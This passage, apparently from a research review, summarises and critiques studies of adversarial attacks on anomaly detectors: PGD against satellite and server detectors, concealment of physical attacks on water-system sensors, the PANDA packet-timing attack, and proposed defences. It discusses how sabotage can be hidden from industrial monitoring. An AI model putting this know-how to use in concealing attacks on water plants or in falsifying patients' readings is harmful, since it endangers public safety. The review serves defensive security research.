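A second detector, MTAD-GAT, resisted somewhat better. The table shows its F1-score before and after PGD.

| Data | No attack | Detector known | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| Servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The scores are better evidence than some of the reported error rates. According to the paper, a third detector, MSCRED, flagged all the data under attack. Its recall, the share of anomalies caught, should therefore be 1, but the paper reports 0.5.

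Tariq and colleagues name both goals, making normal data look anomalous and making anomalous data look normal, but the damage they describe comes mainly from false alarms. Their attacks generally increased the detector's error, and increasing the error on a faulty reading makes the fault easier to detect. The results therefore give little information about how easily an attacker could hide a fault.

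The attacks also had no physical constraints, so PGD could change every channel at every moment without keeping the altered readings consistent with one another. A saboteur with access to one sensor would have far less freedom. But if changes this small are possible in practice, they would suit a saboteur, because the altered readings look almost the same as the originals on a plot.

### Concealing an attack on a water system

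*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) focuses on physical consistency and limited access. It considers an attacker who is already tampering with a water system, for instance by manipulating its pumps, and who also falsifies the readings sent to the control room. The false readings do not affect the water itself, so the attacker can replace the real ones entirely without weakening the physical attack.

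The researchers used data from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and from WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore, where they monitored 82. The detector was an autoencoder trained on normal operation. Three methods of concealment differed in what the attacker needed to know:

- A replay attack repeats readings from an earlier period of normal operation and requires no knowledge of the detector.
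- A white-box attack searches for readings that the known detector will accept.
- A black-box attack trains its own autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to make the anomalous ones look normal.

The table gives the detector's recall, meaning the share of moments during a physical attack that the detector flagged. In the rows for one controller, the attacker could alter only the sensors connected to one of the plant's control computers.

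| Readings the attacker can alter | Method | Simulated network | Testbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One controller's | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller's | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| One controller's, and can read no others | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

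When attackers had access to every sensor, the one who knew nothing about the detector did at least as well as the one who knew everything about it. Recorded normal readings already satisfy the laws of physics and lie inside the region the detector accepts, so an attacker can reuse them without calculating new values.

Replay was much less reliable when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors. In one set of tests on the simulated network, replaying fewer than about 40 of the 43 sensors usually caused more alarms than no concealment, because the replayed values contradicted the genuine ones. One controller's sensors were an exception, perhaps because they measure connected parts of the system and remain consistent with one another. The white-box and black-box methods avoided such contradictions by adjusting readings to fit the rest. On the testbed data, the white-box attacker needed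 to alter only 15 of the 82 sensors to match the result for full access.

The attacker also needed few recordings. With 5% of the normal data, the black-box method reduced recall to 0.22 on the simulated network and 0.24 on the testbed data. The testbed figure is lower than the 0.31 reached with all the data, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance.

Operators may notice an attack even when recall is low. If a detector judges a new reading every 15 minutes, it judges 200 readings during a physical attack that lasts 50 hours. At a recall of 0.14 it flags 28 of them, and one may be enough to start an investigation. However, a recall of 0.14 averaged over many attacks could also mean that the detector catches a few easily and misses the rest completely. The number of such misses would be more useful to an operator than recall.

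*Constrained Concealment Attacks* tested only the attack on anomalous data, so it has no results for attackers who want to cause false alarms. False alarms were common even without an attack. The testbed detector had a false positive rate of about 1% and received readings every second, so it would wrongly flag about 860 seconds in a normal day.

Like APAE's developers, the researchers argue that adversarial training does not apply to their detector. Artificial anomalies might make adversarial training possible, as they did for factory images, but they would have to follow the plant's physics. Otherwise the detector might learn to recognise physically impossible readings but still accept plausible forged ones.

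### From altered numbers back to real packets

An intruder can use an attack on stored numbers only if the altered numbers can be converted back into real traffic. PANDA, an attack framework from 2024, was designed for this conversion. It turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image in which each row is a packet and each column is one bit of its description. An attacker can apply image methods to this image and then convert it back into packets. To keep the traffic working, PANDA alters only the 32 columns that record the time between packets.

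Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that converting the altered images back into network traffic undoes most of the attack. They applied PANDA to recorded traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers. In memory, the altered images clearly changed the detector's reconstruction error. After the researchers saved them as packet captures, the standard file format for recorded traffic, and read them back, the scores returned almost to their original values. A capture stores times in whole microseconds and its timestamps must run forwards, so it could not store the exact changes the attack had calculated.

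The size of the perturbation probably contributed. Bunzel and Siwakoti used an ε of 0.5 on bits that start as 0 or 1, and their method keeps every value between 0 and 1. Any bit that the attack changes therefore ends at 0.5. Bits in a packet can only be 0 or 1, so converting the image back to a packet must turn each of these values into one or the other.

It is also uncertain whether the attack in memory would have evaded the detector. The printed formula adds the gradient of the reconstruction error, which increases the error, and the researchers chose ε = 0.5 because the error peaked there. The detector treats traffic with a larger error as more anomalous, so the method as printed raises alarms instead of avoiding them. The paper gives no evasion rate to settle this. The loss of the perturbation on saving is still informative, since rounding affects changes in either direction.

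The water-system researchers found no comparable obstacle. They ran their detector live on the WADI testbed and repeated five physical manipulations from the recorded data. The detector caught four of the five without concealment, but none when either the white-box or the black-box method was used to hide them. The black-box method needed about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, while the detector received a new set every 10 seconds.

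Sensor values are easier to forge than packet timings because the detector takes the reported number as its input. The researchers only simulated the attacker's control over the readings, so although the test showed that the calculation is fast enough for a running plant, it did not measure how hard it is to break into one.

### Defences against an attacker who does not expect them

Bunzel and Siwakoti added two checks to the autoencoder. Both rely on PANDA altering only the timing bits. The Residual Localisation Detector calculates the share of the total reconstruction error that falls in the 32 timing columns. For cameras, that share averaged about 4% in unaltered traffic and 32% in altered traffic, and the check raises an alarm at 16%. The Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency Detector uses a separate small autoencoder that learns normal timing patterns.

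| Check | Data tested | Altered windows caught | Unaltered windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual localisation | In memory | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 2 of 39,058 |
| Perturbation consistency | Saved captures | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) | 1 of 1,342 |

Despite the overall figure of 99.7%, residual localisation did poorly on two attacks against a smart light bulb. It caught only 28% of the altered windows for port scanning, in which an intruder looks for open services, and 24% for service detection, in which the intruder identifies them. There were only 111 misses in total, so these cases must have made up a very small part of the test.

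The 98.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because saving the traffic had already returned its scores almost to their original malicious levels. The ordinary detector should have caught much of it on its own.

Both checks depend on the attacker not knowing about them. Bunzel and Siwakoti point out that an attacker could leave the timing unchanged and alter other parts of the packets, or optimise against the checks directly, but they did not test either attack.

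*ROAST* makes the same assumption about patient data. Its attacker falsifies a vital sign to mislead a prediction model downstream of the anomaly detector. For example, a false glucose reading could make the system recommend insulin the patient does not need. The attacker keeps the reading within a plausible range but does not try to lower its anomaly score. The study therefore measures how well detectors catch attacks aimed at another model, which is easier than resisting an evasion attack on the detector itself.

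Training on the less vulnerable patients raised recall by an average of 16.2% against black-box attacks and 3.93% against one white-box attack, compared with ordinary training on all patients. Average recall also rose for the patients left out of the training data, from 0.65 to 0.71. Against PGD, however, recall was 0.62, lower than the 0.65 for detectors trained on all patients with attacked examples added. For a nearest-neighbour detector under the white-box attack, precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten alarms were false.

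The largest gain, 89.8%, came from intensive-care data in which the attacker set pacemaker rates between 150 and 200 beats per minute. The highest rate recorded in that dataset was 130, so a fixed limit at 130 would have caught all of these readings. The gain may therefore be weak evidence of similar gains on attacks that are harder to spot.

Several detectors also used a questionable threshold, the median score of their training data, so a detector trained only on normal readings would flag about half of them. The researchers chose this threshold because attacked examples made up half of the training data in their own method, and they kept it for the ordinary detectors to make the comparison equal. Recall can be compared at this threshold, but a hospital could not use a detector that rejects half of its patients' genuine readings.

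### Recorded data and deployed detectors

Most of these experiments replay a fixed recording, which cannot respond to what the detector does. In a running plant, a false alarm may lead an operator to close a valve, which changes later readings. The attacker then has to keep the forged readings consistent with a plant that no longer follows the recording. An operator might also ask a colleague to check a tank in person, which would expose even a perfect forgery. Experiments on recorded data cannot show whether the attacker or the defender benefits more from such reactions.

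Tests on recordings also leave out the work of gaining access. Tariq and colleagues assume that the attacker has compromised a sensor or its data link, and *ROAST* assumes access to the path between the sensor and the patient's phone. These assumptions are reasonable for measuring a detector's weakness, but they provide no estimate of how often anyone could exploit it.

The satellite study came closest to testing a deployed system. CLMPPCA was in use at the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, and after Tariq and colleagues reported the weakness, the detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed version. When the paper appeared, the system was offline and the developers were looking for a defence. Their reproduction confirms that the deployed detector was vulnerable as well as the researchers' copy, although the people who demonstrated the attack had the operator's cooperation.

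None of the studies described here documents a hostile attack of either kind on a deployed one-class detector. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an attack on neural networks that inspect program files, but those networks are malware classifiers, not one-class detectors. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful attack on anomalous data leaves no alarm to investigate, and operators may attribute the false alarms from a successful attack on normal data to a faulty detector.
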